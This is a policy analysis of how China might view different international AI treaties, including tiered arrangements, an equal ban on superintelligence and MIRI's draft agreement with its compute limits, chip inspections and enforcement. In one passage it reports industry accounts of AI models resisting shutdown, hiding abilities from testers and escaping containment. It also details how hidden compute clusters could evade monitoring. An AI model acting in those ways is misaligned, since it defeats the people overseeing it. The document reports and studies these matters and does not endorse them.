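Su and Jia expect pressure to have the opposite effect. They argue that blockades push the target to replace foreign technology faster, citing DeepSeek as an example. China's conduct in the 1960s supports them, because it built a bomb and stayed out of the nuclear powers' treaties even though those powers were far stronger. McGuire's forecast depends on China being unable to repeat that with chips. He estimates in the podcast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and by his reading of Huawei's own plans it will be 17 times worse in two years. If those figures hold, pressure might eventually work, but it would also confirm Beijing's belief that the United States is trying to contain it.

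### Three versions of a tiered treaty

How much of this matters depends on the treaty. Three versions cover most of the possibilities.

| Version | Who may develop the most powerful AI | What China would receive |
|---|---|---|
| China in the lower tier | The United States, perhaps with a few allies | AI services or chips |
| A shared upper tier | The United States and China | Equal rank, perhaps looser chip controls |
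| A rule in neutral wording | Anyone who qualifies for a licence | The right to apply |

### China in the lower tier

If a tiered treaty required China to stop its most advanced AI work while the United States continued, every step of the containment argument would apply. China would rank below its rival. It would need large compensation, and both of the obvious forms have serious defects.

One would be access to American AI services. Mallaby likes closed models because the developer can switch them off. He recalls that Anthropic did this when it found that hackers were using its Claude model in an attack on Mexico. To a government that depended on such a service for its hospitals or factories, the same switch would be a threat. Dodge and Hochberg give a recent example of how quickly access can disappear. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled,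 and the company withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. (It has since released newer Fable models.)

The other inducement would be chips, which are harder to take back once delivered. But chips that can run a hospital's software can also contribute to a forbidden training run, so the supplier would want to monitor them or deliver them in small batches. Either would keep China dependent on the supplier. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* observes that Beijing knows Washington could cut off advanced chips at any time, and that a temporary pause in the controls does not change this expectation. China would keep subsidising its own chip industry whatever the treaty promised.

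American officials have given Beijing reason to think this way. McGuire says in the podcast that there was once a case for letting Chinese companies train models on American cloud services, because Washington could then "press a button" and shut them off. He now considers the arrangement a loophole, but his account shows that American officials have seen access as a form of control as well as a benefit.

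China did accept a lower status in the Antarctic Treaty until it had done enough research to earn a vote. A similar path to promotion would be hard to design for AI, because lower-tier states would promise not to train frontier models and so couldn't earn promotion by training them. Negotiators would need another test, such as years of successful inspections, and the United States would have to agree in advance to let China move up if it passed. Without that promise, Beijing would almost certainly refuse a lower tier.

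### China beside the United States

Mallaby's proposal is much more attractive to Beijing. He is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and wrote a book about Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He supported the chip controls in 2023, but in the spring of 2026, after a book tour in China, he argued in The New York Times that the controls had failed and that the United States and China should negotiate on AI safety as Washington and Moscow once did on nuclear weapons.

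He explains the plan in The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), an interview published days before the Beijing summit. Both governments would review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Neither would allow open-weight releases of such models, because criminals and terrorists could remove the safeguards. Once Washington and Beijing agreed, he says, "everybody else would have to sign up", since no other country can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. In the podcast he adds that other countries could have AI as long as they did not use it in an open and dangerous form, a bargain modelled on the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy.

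Mallaby would not drop the chip controls in advance, but he calls looser controls a "sweetener" that might be worth offering if the deal required it. He thinks the controls achieve little because China is only about six months behind, so the United States would not lose much by trading them away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Beijing could still value looser controls highly, because Chinese companies are short of chips.

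The proposal is only partly like the NPT, because its ban on open weights would also bind the United States and China, while the NPT lets the five nuclear powers keep the weapons it forbids to others. In the interview and the podcast, Mallaby doesn't say whether Brazil or France could train a powerful closed model of its own. If they could, the inequality would lie mainly in who wrote the rules and who supplied the technology. A full tiered treaty would hurt Beijing most, because it would also forbid those countries to train such models.

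China would gain a good deal from the treaty, which would recognise it as the equal of the United States and let its companies keep working at the frontier, perhaps with better chips. Its fear of being frozen in second place would remain only if the two countries also agreed to cap their own development. Mallaby mentions possible limits on an arms race between them but treats these as a separate matter.

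It is less clear how much Beijing values the right to build the most powerful AI. According to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. If so, a licence to develop superintelligence would matter to them chiefly as insurance and as proof that the United States did not rank above China.

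A privileged position in a tiered treaty would be politically difficult for Beijing, which would have to defend it to the other members of WAICO. American diplomats would face the same complaint, but unlike their Chinese counterparts, they have not spent three years campaigning against exclusive groups. China would also have to stop releasing its most advanced models with open weights.

China may be moving away from open weights anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how much longer his firm could keep its models open. Mallaby expects Beijing would restrict a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos to protect Chinese networks. But he warns that it might restrict such a model at home while allowing its export, which could endanger Western networks more than Chinese ones. If Beijing did limit open release in its own interest, a treaty would add little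 to the burden on China and would at least spread the blame.

Upper-tier countries could address part of the problem by sharing the benefits. They could guarantee cheap access to reviewed models, train engineers and pay for data centres abroad. China could do more of this if looser chip controls eased its own shortage. But a country that receives a service still can't build its own and depends on the provider. The guarantee would be more credible if several suppliers gave it, so that neither Washington nor Beijing alone could cut a customer off.

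A UN mandate would address a different complaint, that two governments had decided for everyone. The Security Council could bind all states, but the two privileged developers would each hold a veto there, so its mandate might make the privilege look worse. The General Assembly would confer more legitimacy, but even a large vote there does not stop excluded or resentful states from objecting to a hierarchy. The Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, and Beijing, then outside the UN, still rejected the treaty.

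The most effective concession would be to open the upper tier to any country that met published safety standards, and to help countries that wanted to meet them. China could then describe its place in that tier as a responsibility that others might share. But every new member would add another set of developers, and a tiered treaty is meant to keep their number small. An entry test strict enough to do that would revive the original complaint.

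Beijing may never face this choice, because Washington might not offer it. McGuire told Mallaby that a world in which the two countries managed AI together would be "profoundly more risky" than one with a large American lead. Beijing's interest in a deal is also uncertain. Mallaby based his optimism on about 30 conversations over eight days, mostly with researchers and company leaders, who often raised AI safety before he did. But his Chinese translator cautioned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate. Mallaby says he is not at all certain of getting a deal.

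### A neutral rule that only the leader can use

A treaty could avoid naming any privileged state. It might allow anyone with a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, and grant licences only to applicants with a secure data centre, approved chips and a record of passing safety tests. Every country would have the same right to apply. But if the only approved chips were American, and Washington still restricted their sale, no Chinese company could qualify without American permission.

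The choice of limit matters just as much. Suppose the United States has 16 units of computing power and China has one, roughly the ratio 80,000 Hours estimates. A rule that let each country double its total would give the United States 32 units and China two, keeping the ratio the same but widening the gap from 15 units to 30. A rule that capped each country at ten units would force the United States to shut down six and let China grow tenfold. Each rule sets the same terms for both countries, but either government could call one fair and the other an attack.

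A limit on models would affect China less than a limit on chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months in the spring of 2026. Most other estimates are well above that, but even an eight-month gap is small beside a 16-fold difference in computing power. If both countries stopped at their present models, China would be slightly behind, whereas stopping at their present number of chips would leave it far behind in how many models it could run and how widely it could use them.

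Beijing would probably notice if a treaty's equal wording had unequal effects, since it attacked the 1963 test ban on those grounds. It accepted such effects in the later test ban after winning changes to the text. In an AI treaty, the equivalent concessions might be a role in writing the licence tests, an international body to apply them, and approval for Chinese chips. China would also need enough chips to use its licence. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 it may not have the computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time unless the United States supplies some. A right to train large models would then be of little use, and Beijing would probably demand an end to the chip controls as part of the treaty.

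Americans could distrust the same rule for the opposite reason. On Dodge and Hochberg's reasoning, a neutral limit would hold back the United States, which would obey it, and leave China free to cheat. They doubt that inspectors could tell whether China was complying, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email with no visible change. This is a good argument against inspecting every use of a model, but a weaker one against limiting very large training runs, which need large data centres. Inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing.

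### Keeping AI from non-state groups

American and Chinese experts agree most readily on a different kind of barrier, one between governments and groups such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua centre have brought experts from the two countries together since October 2019 in a track-two dialogue, in which participants do not formally represent their governments. The experts had met 14 times by June 2026, according to the Tsinghua centre's report on AI in China and the United States.

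Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by members of both delegations. Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, so that a terrorist refused help by an American system could not get it from a Chinese one. He also wants the governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up emergency channels in case a group disguises its attack as the work of the other country. Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these steps but thinks they will succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose. He points out that computers and biological laboratories are much harder to watch than nuclear plants.

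The Chinese contributors accept most of Chan's proposals and add conditions. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to begin with narrow problems, such as hacking and the design of dangerous viruses, and to leave room for countries to develop. Zheng Lefeng points out, as Su and Jia do not, that the NPT was aimed at states but over the decades also helped to keep nuclear material from terrorists. It did this through controls on materials, a duty on every government to supervise its own companies, and a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doesn't think this can be copied directly, because AI is much cheaper and more widespread. He wants governments to focus on the most catastrophic uses, avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and take the resulting rules to the UN.

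Such a barrier ranks no state below another, because every government would have the same duty to keep dangerous capabilities from groups on its own territory. The United States would police American hackers, China Chinese ones and Brazil its own. Zheng says the aim is not to constrain either country's AI development. Security Council Resolution 1540 is a legal precedent. Since 2004 it has required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The resolution left the NPT's two classes in place but added a duty that applies to both. Despite his doubts about Beijing, McGuire also sees room for such cooperation. He cites quiet US contacts with Moscow over locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from using a nuclear weapon, which made both countries safer without changing the balance between them.

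The rule could still become unequal in practice. A ban on releasing dangerous models with open weights would affect Chinese companies more than the leading American ones, which already keep their best models closed. It would also take those models away from users in poor countries who cannot afford the alternatives. In the Tsinghua centre's March collection, the centre's Xiao Qian suggests a compromise in which developers could openly release models with ordinary reasoning and programming skills but restrict those that tests have shown can help to make weapons. Sun warns against treating developing countries simply as unsafe places. If suppliers refused to serve any country with weak police, a rule meant to stop criminals would shut out poor states.

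The two governments would also have to agree on who counts as a non-state actor. Li Qiang, a contributor to the Tsinghua collection and a namesake of the Chinese premier, uses the term to include companies, universities and charities as well as armed groups. That definition covers OpenAI and DeepSeek, so a rule that kept non-state actors from building the most powerful models would come close to banning private development. The other contributors plainly mean terrorists and criminals. An agreement using their definition would let American and Chinese laboratories keep building more capable systems, so it would not address the danger that one of those laboratories loses control of one.

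## Whether an equal ban would appeal more to Beijing

An equal ban would address that danger directly, because it would forbid laboratories in every country to build superintelligence. Beijing would also not have to choose between a lower tier that it would resent and an upper tier that it would have to defend to its partners. But even if the same rule applied to China, the United States and Brazil, it could burden one of them far more than another, or leave one of them much stronger afterwards.

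If every government agreed to stop training new general-purpose models next month, American companies would lose the most, since they have the most work under way. They would also keep the best models in the world, and about 16 times as much computing power as China to run them on. Beijing could call the ban fair if it counted what each country gave up, but it judged the 1963 partial test ban by what each country had left, and by that standard it could call this one unfair.

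### What Beijing would gain

A single rule for everyone is the easiest design to reconcile with what China has told other governments since 2023. Chinese diplomats would not have to explain to Indonesia or South Africa why Chinese companies could build something that theirs could not.

A ban would also stop the United States, which is ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, China would stay roughly that far behind. For Beijing this is worse than catching up but better than a race in which the gap grows. The gap could grow quickly if American models began to do most of the research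 on their successors, or if, as McGuire expects, Chinese companies ran short of chips.

China also can't protect itself from an American accident by being careful at home. If an American laboratory lost control of a superintelligent system, people in China would suffer along with everyone else. Beijing currently has no say in what American laboratories do, and a ban would give it one.

### What Beijing would give up

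China says every country has a right to develop AI, and a ban would limit that right for all of them. Scher and colleagues try to keep the limit narrow. They would let people keep using existing AI and encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. They would also lift the ban once researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of control, though Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. Beijing has promised developing countries a share of the technology. Under a ban, it would have to tell them that the most powerful part was closed indefinitely, by a rule written after the richest countries had trained their own models.

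A ban might also lock in China's current lag, which is much larger in chips than in models. The treaty's details would determine whether China could ever close the gap in chips.

An equal ban would also require inspectors to watch the data centres where somebody might train a superintelligent system, because no such systems exist to be counted the way warheads are. Those data centres hold company secrets, personal records and sometimes military work. China has admitted foreign inspectors to civilian chemical plants but has kept them out of its nuclear weapons sites.

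Equal wording did not persuade Beijing to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty would have required China to give up weapons it already had, whereas a ban on superintelligence would deny it something it might develop. The ban's appeal therefore depends on how likely Beijing thinks China is to develop superintelligence first, and what it thinks would happen then.

### An illustrative model

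A small model shows how these beliefs interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what Beijing thinks.

Let winning a race to superintelligence be worth 1 to China. China wins with probability w, and coming second costs it d. The race ends in catastrophe with probability c, at a cost of L. If there is a ban, a rival breaks it and gets ahead with probability q. China's three choices are then worth:

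- Racing: (1 − c)(w − (1 − w)d) − cL
- An equal ban: −qd
- The lower tier, while the rival keeps building: −(1 − c)d − cL

If China races, it loses L with probability c, the chance of a catastrophe. Otherwise it gains 1 if it wins or loses d if it comes second. In the lower tier, China runs the same risk of catastrophe because its rival is still building, and if there is no catastrophe it is certain to come second. Under the ban, the only remaining risk is cheating.

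Suppose that coming second is half as bad as winning is good (d = 0.5), that a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good (L = 5), and that a rival has a one-in-five chance of breaking the ban (q = 0.2). The results then depend on the other two beliefs.

| Chance of catastrophe (c) | China's chance of winning (w) | Racing | Equal ban | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 percent | −0.275 | −0.1 | −0.95 |
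| None | 50 percent | 0.25 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| None | 20 percent | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 10 percent | 80 percent | 0.13 | −0.1 | −0.95 |

A change in China's estimate of either its chance of winning or the risk of catastrophe is enough to reverse its choice. With even odds of winning, China should prefer the ban once it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 7 percent. If it thinks catastrophe is impossible, it should still prefer the ban when its chance of winning is below about 27 percent. A government confident of winning would race even at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

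In this model, the lower tier is worse for China than racing whenever China has any chance of winning. The difference is (1 − c)w(1 + d), which is 0.675 in the first row. The United States would therefore have to offer China compensation worth about two thirds of victory just to make the lower tier as good as racing, and it's hard to imagine what that would be.

The table does not include a shared upper tier, but it would resemble a race under safety rules. If those rules halved the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, China's result would rise from −0.275 to about −0.01, slightly better than under the ban. Beijing would therefore prefer an equal ban to sharing the upper tier with the United States only if it doubts that the two countries could develop superintelligence much more safely together than separately.

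The model counts a rival's cheating only as a loss of rank for China, although a secret project could also end in catastrophe. Adding that risk lowers the ban's result in the first row from −0.1 to −0.19, which is still better than racing. The model also omits China's own chance to cheat, the ordinary economic benefits of better AI, and the cost of inspection. It assumes that one developer is as dangerous as two. If a lone American developer would proceed more carefully, the lower tier would be less bad than the table suggests, though China would still come second.

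### What Beijing believes about losing control

The best recent evidence on the first belief comes from TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that the committee published the document on 14 September 2026, after working with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The document came out ten days before the Washington summit.

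TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems and progress speeds up. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology could develop faster than people can foresee or control, or in a direction they don't expect. American advocates of a ban make a similar argument.

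*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that TC260 lists disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models. The committee also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of the systems meant to contain them. MIRI campaigns for a halt and picked these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate. The memo is therefore good evidence of what Chinese officials have said but not of how much weight they give it.

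The framework's previous version already showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). MIRI quotes two senior officials who have expressed similar worries. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a serious and obvious danger that people ignore. Ding came closer than most Chinese officials to criticising the race. But a ban would go further than Zhang's stop button, because it would prevent anyone from building the system rather than halt it once it had gone wrong.

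TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation and development its first priority, on the first page after the preface, though it wants development and safety to have equal weight. The document's chapters classify risks, propose technical safeguards and give guidelines to developers and users, but none is devoted to halting development. The day after publication, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said governments should quickly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that Beijing put equal emphasis on development and security.

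Beijing also defines "safety" more broadly than MIRI's argument does. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning about AI risks, and what we…"), a South Korean analysis, notes that TC260 classes supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. The committee's principles of trustworthy AI also include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to have to take sides. OhmyNews concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while Beijing fears that it will escape the order of state and society, with American controls as one of the causes. If so, Chinese negotiators could demand access to chips as a safety measure, and not only as a concession in exchange for a deal.

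These statements show that Beijing puts the chance of catastrophe above zero, but not how far above. An official who thought the chance was 2 percent could have written the same preface as one who thought it was 20 percent. Under the model, with even odds of winning, the first official should race and the second should want a ban.

### AI Plus and what Chinese companies want

The second belief is about whether China can win, which depends on its goal. In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a programme called AI Plus. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, says in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance") that the programme aims to spread AI throughout society. The academy expects a "flywheel" in which new technology leads to new uses, which lead to more new technology. The State Council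 wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

A country can meet those targets with cheap, reliable models and enough chips to run them, without superintelligence. A narrow ban would leave most of AI Plus untouched, and a Chinese leader who cared chiefly about factories and hospitals might give up superintelligence without much regret. This fits Kyle Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. But the programme depends on general-purpose models that keep improving, so a ban that stopped them from improving would hurt it badly.

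Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's annual cloud-computing conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was self-improving superintelligence. He said Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already announced it would spend on computing infrastructure over three years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company is aiming for AGI.

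Wu was selling cloud services, so he had a reason to promise a lot. Alibaba's aims also don't commit the government, which stopped the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group in 2020 and could stop this project too. Still, an equal ban would require Beijing to forbid something that one of China's largest companies publicly says it wants to build. So far Beijing has let Alibaba pursue superintelligence without adopting the goal itself, so it can still either adopt the goal or ban the work.

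### The MIRI draft: limits on training

These arguments can be checked against the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the latest version under the same title in July 2026, and they still say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They start from the belief, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the model above, the ban would be the obvious choice for anyone who held that belief.

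The draft defines superintelligence by its danger, as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be that capable, so Scher and colleagues limit the computation that goes into it:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
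- Below 10^22 operations, developers may do as they like.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10^23 operations.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the main limit. Epoch AI's estimates put Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 15 times the limit and xAI's Grok 4 at about 500 times. The main limit would therefore stop both the Chinese and the American company from training such models, while a limit of 10^26 would stop only the American one.

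Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. Without further restrictions, a model trained at the limit two years later could match one that would take nine times as much computation today.

The draft does not require anyone to delete existing models, so American companies could keep selling better models than their Chinese competitors, whose lag would stop shrinking. Distillation, which helps Chinese companies keep up, would be limited as a form of training. The draft would therefore freeze China in second place, which is what Beijing is said to fear from a tiered treaty. But it would freeze the United States too, and China's lag of less than a year would matter less if American models had stopped improving.

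### The MIRI draft: chips

Under the draft, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that the government has declared to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, and would then have to update their lists of these clusters every 90 days.

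Under an equal ban, owners would keep their chips, so the United States would keep its 16-fold advantage in computing power. It could no longer use that advantage to train larger models, but it could run far more copies of existing ones. China wants AI in every factory, so the difference in computing power matters more to it than the gap between American and Chinese models.

The rules on trade are more favourable to China. The treaty's technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between member countries, whereas American officials now refuse sales of the most powerful chips to China by default. This would be a large change if Washington brought its own rules into line, but the draft doesn't oblige it to. Treaty approval would be of little use to Beijing if American law still forbade the sale, so Chinese negotiators would presumably want a firmer promise.

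The rules on making chips are much worse for Beijing. The United States and China would both have to consent to any transfer of chipmaking equipment, so Washington could keep blocking the machines China most wants. The draft would also restrict research on better AI chips and better ways to make them, because more efficient chips are easier to hide. The restriction would apply to both Nvidia and Huawei, but Huawei is far behind and would have trouble catching up if it needed permission for the research.

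China has spent years trying to end its reliance on foreign chips, and it now calls the loss of foreign supply a safety risk, so it would probably find this part of the technical scheme the least acceptable. Negotiators could let every country develop chips up to the level of the best existing ones and no further. That would be fairer to China, but there would be more chips and more factories to monitor.

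Taiwan is a further complication because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which Taiwan accepts international inspectors without being a member of the NPT. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would scrutinize the wording of such a clause, but it has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for decades.

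### The MIRI draft: who decides

The draft forbids the same things to every country, but it gives the United States and China far more power than the rest. They would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. Both would have to agree to every new measure, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. They could also amend the treaty without a vote by anyone else. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

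American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve, in writing and on the spot, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need both signatures. So would an American company, which means a Chinese official could stop a modest project in California.

| Part of the draft | Where it is equal | Where it is tiered in practice |
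|---|---|---|
| Training limits | The same limits bind every member | Countries keep the models they already have |
| Use of existing AI | Every member may continue under monitoring | The United States has far more chips to run it on |
| Chip sales | Sales between any two members are normally approved | Few members make chips to sell |
| Chipmaking equipment | Every transfer needs the Council's consent | The United States and China each have a veto |
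| Chip research | The same restrictions bind every company | Nvidia keeps its lead over Huawei |
| Decisions | Every member may propose changes | Only the Council's members adopt them |
| Inspection | Every member accepts it | The United States and China see all the data and approve training runs |

Scher and colleagues say this reflects geopolitical reality and lets the agreement change quickly. They think powerful countries might join the Council later. The arrangement has attractions for Beijing because it would make China the formal equal of the United States, as the Security Council and the NPT do in their own fields, without letting China build anything that others may not.

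But it would not be the equal decision-making that China demands at the UN, and Beijing would be one of the two governments telling everyone else what to do. China's partners would have a weaker complaint than under a tiered treaty, since the ban would bind Chinese companies as well as their own, but they would still have had almost no say in it. A larger council, or one answerable to the General Assembly, would fit Chinese doctrine better but would decide more slowly.

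### Inspectors in the data centre

Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring of every declared data centre. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. They could rerun some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. The technical body might also require devices on chips that let the Council switch the chips off remotely. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by insisting on slow cables.

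Sensitive sites would have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but military data centres would not be exempt. These terms go well beyond the chemical inspections that China accepts, which are visits, not a permanent presence. Washington would find them just as hard to accept, because it would have to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI or Pentagon buildings.

Monitoring people would be more sensitive than monitoring machines. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in each other's countries and place auditors inside organisations likely to break the rules. Members would have to offer asylum to people who reported violations. Beijing treats a great deal of technical information as a state secret, so it would be unlikely to welcome an agreement that let an AI researcher give some of it to a foreign body and move abroad with their family.

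China and the United States could also each block a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret project on their own territory, because such inspections would need the consent of the whole Council. That protects both governments from harassment, but it makes cheating easier, which raises q in the model and makes the ban less attractive to each of them. Routine monitoring would still not need a vote, and each country would have its own intelligence services.

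The draft makes up for this with a much harsher measure. A member with credible evidence that another country was building superintelligence could, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression. The Council would review the strike afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the attacking country could block any finding against itself.

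The rule would let China attack an American data centre and the United States attack a Chinese one. But the United States has more military bases near China than China has near the United States, and Beijing would surely notice. A Chinese government seems unlikely to sign a text that approves American strikes on its territory in advance, and no ban needs such a clause. The chemical weapons ban works without one, although Scher and colleagues think that stating the threat openly would make cheating less tempting.

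Leaving would be costly too. A member would have to give a year's notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If China joined and later withdrew, it would risk losing the chip industry it has built at great expense.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. In one possible sequence, the United States and China would begin by jointly declaring that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other each year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles an early step in this sequence, and Beijing has itself recommended a gradual approach since 2023.

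### Enforcing a ban inside China

Even if Beijing signed, Chinese companies and local officials might still break the rules. ControlAI, a British campaign group, assumes in its treaty plan *A Narrow Path* that each country would have an AI regulator with some independence from politicians. Chinese regulators lack that independence. They follow the Party's priorities and often enforce rules in campaigns, strictly for a while and then less so. A regulator that found a forbidden training run at a favoured company might come under pressure to overlook it.

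Local governments are another weak point. After China began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials have similar reasons to protect a successful AI company or a large data centre. A company might also get round a limit without their help, for instance by training several permitted models on smuggled chips and merging them. The central government might itself lose interest in the treaty once China could make enough of its own advanced chips.

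A ban is still possible. China's civil nuclear industry has a good reputation for safety even though its regulators answer to the Party, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work alongside them. A treaty should therefore rely on competent central agencies and outside checks, without expecting regulators to be independent.

Monitoring the hardware helps because foreign inspectors who can read a data centre's electricity meter rely less on the honesty of the local official who signed its report. Each H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. They also need power lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

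By their figures for the speed of an H100, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the 10^24-operation limit in about 12 days but would need roughly 16 years to match the computation used for Grok 4. Hardware monitoring could therefore miss some violations and still prevent a secret project on the scale of today's largest models.

This protection would weaken as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after three years the same hidden cluster could match Grok 4 in about seven months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, but monitoring electricity use would not reveal that research. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them, and they would use interviews and informants to find out what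 those researchers are doing. They would also allow a researcher's own government to supervise the interviews, so a Chinese researcher would probably tell an American interviewer very little.

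## What Chinese scientists' support for prohibition indicates

Among China's most senior AI scientists, one has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and at least two others have signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. MIRI lists statements by such scientists, alongside Xi Jinping's, as signs that China wants to cooperate. But a scientist's willingness to sign a text is evidence of Beijing's position only to the extent that Beijing would have stopped him from signing one it disliked.

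### The statement and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute uses "superintelligence" in the strict sense, not Washington's. The statement has gathered more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

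The statement is much vaguer than MIRI's draft treaty. It contains no compute threshold, inspections or penalties, so a person could sign it without wanting Chinese officials to inspect Californian data centres. Some supporters read it loosely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, who calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets it as saying that, under present conditions, nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He thinks people can support it without having a particular short-term policy in mind.

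The second condition, public buy-in, would be awkward in a treaty because negotiators would have to agree on whose buy-in counts. The institute cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. In China, the government could declare that the public had agreed, leaving only the scientific condition to restrain it.

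Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that two prominent Chinese scientists signed the statement. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Hardin's announcement, aimed mainly at Americans, mentions neither.

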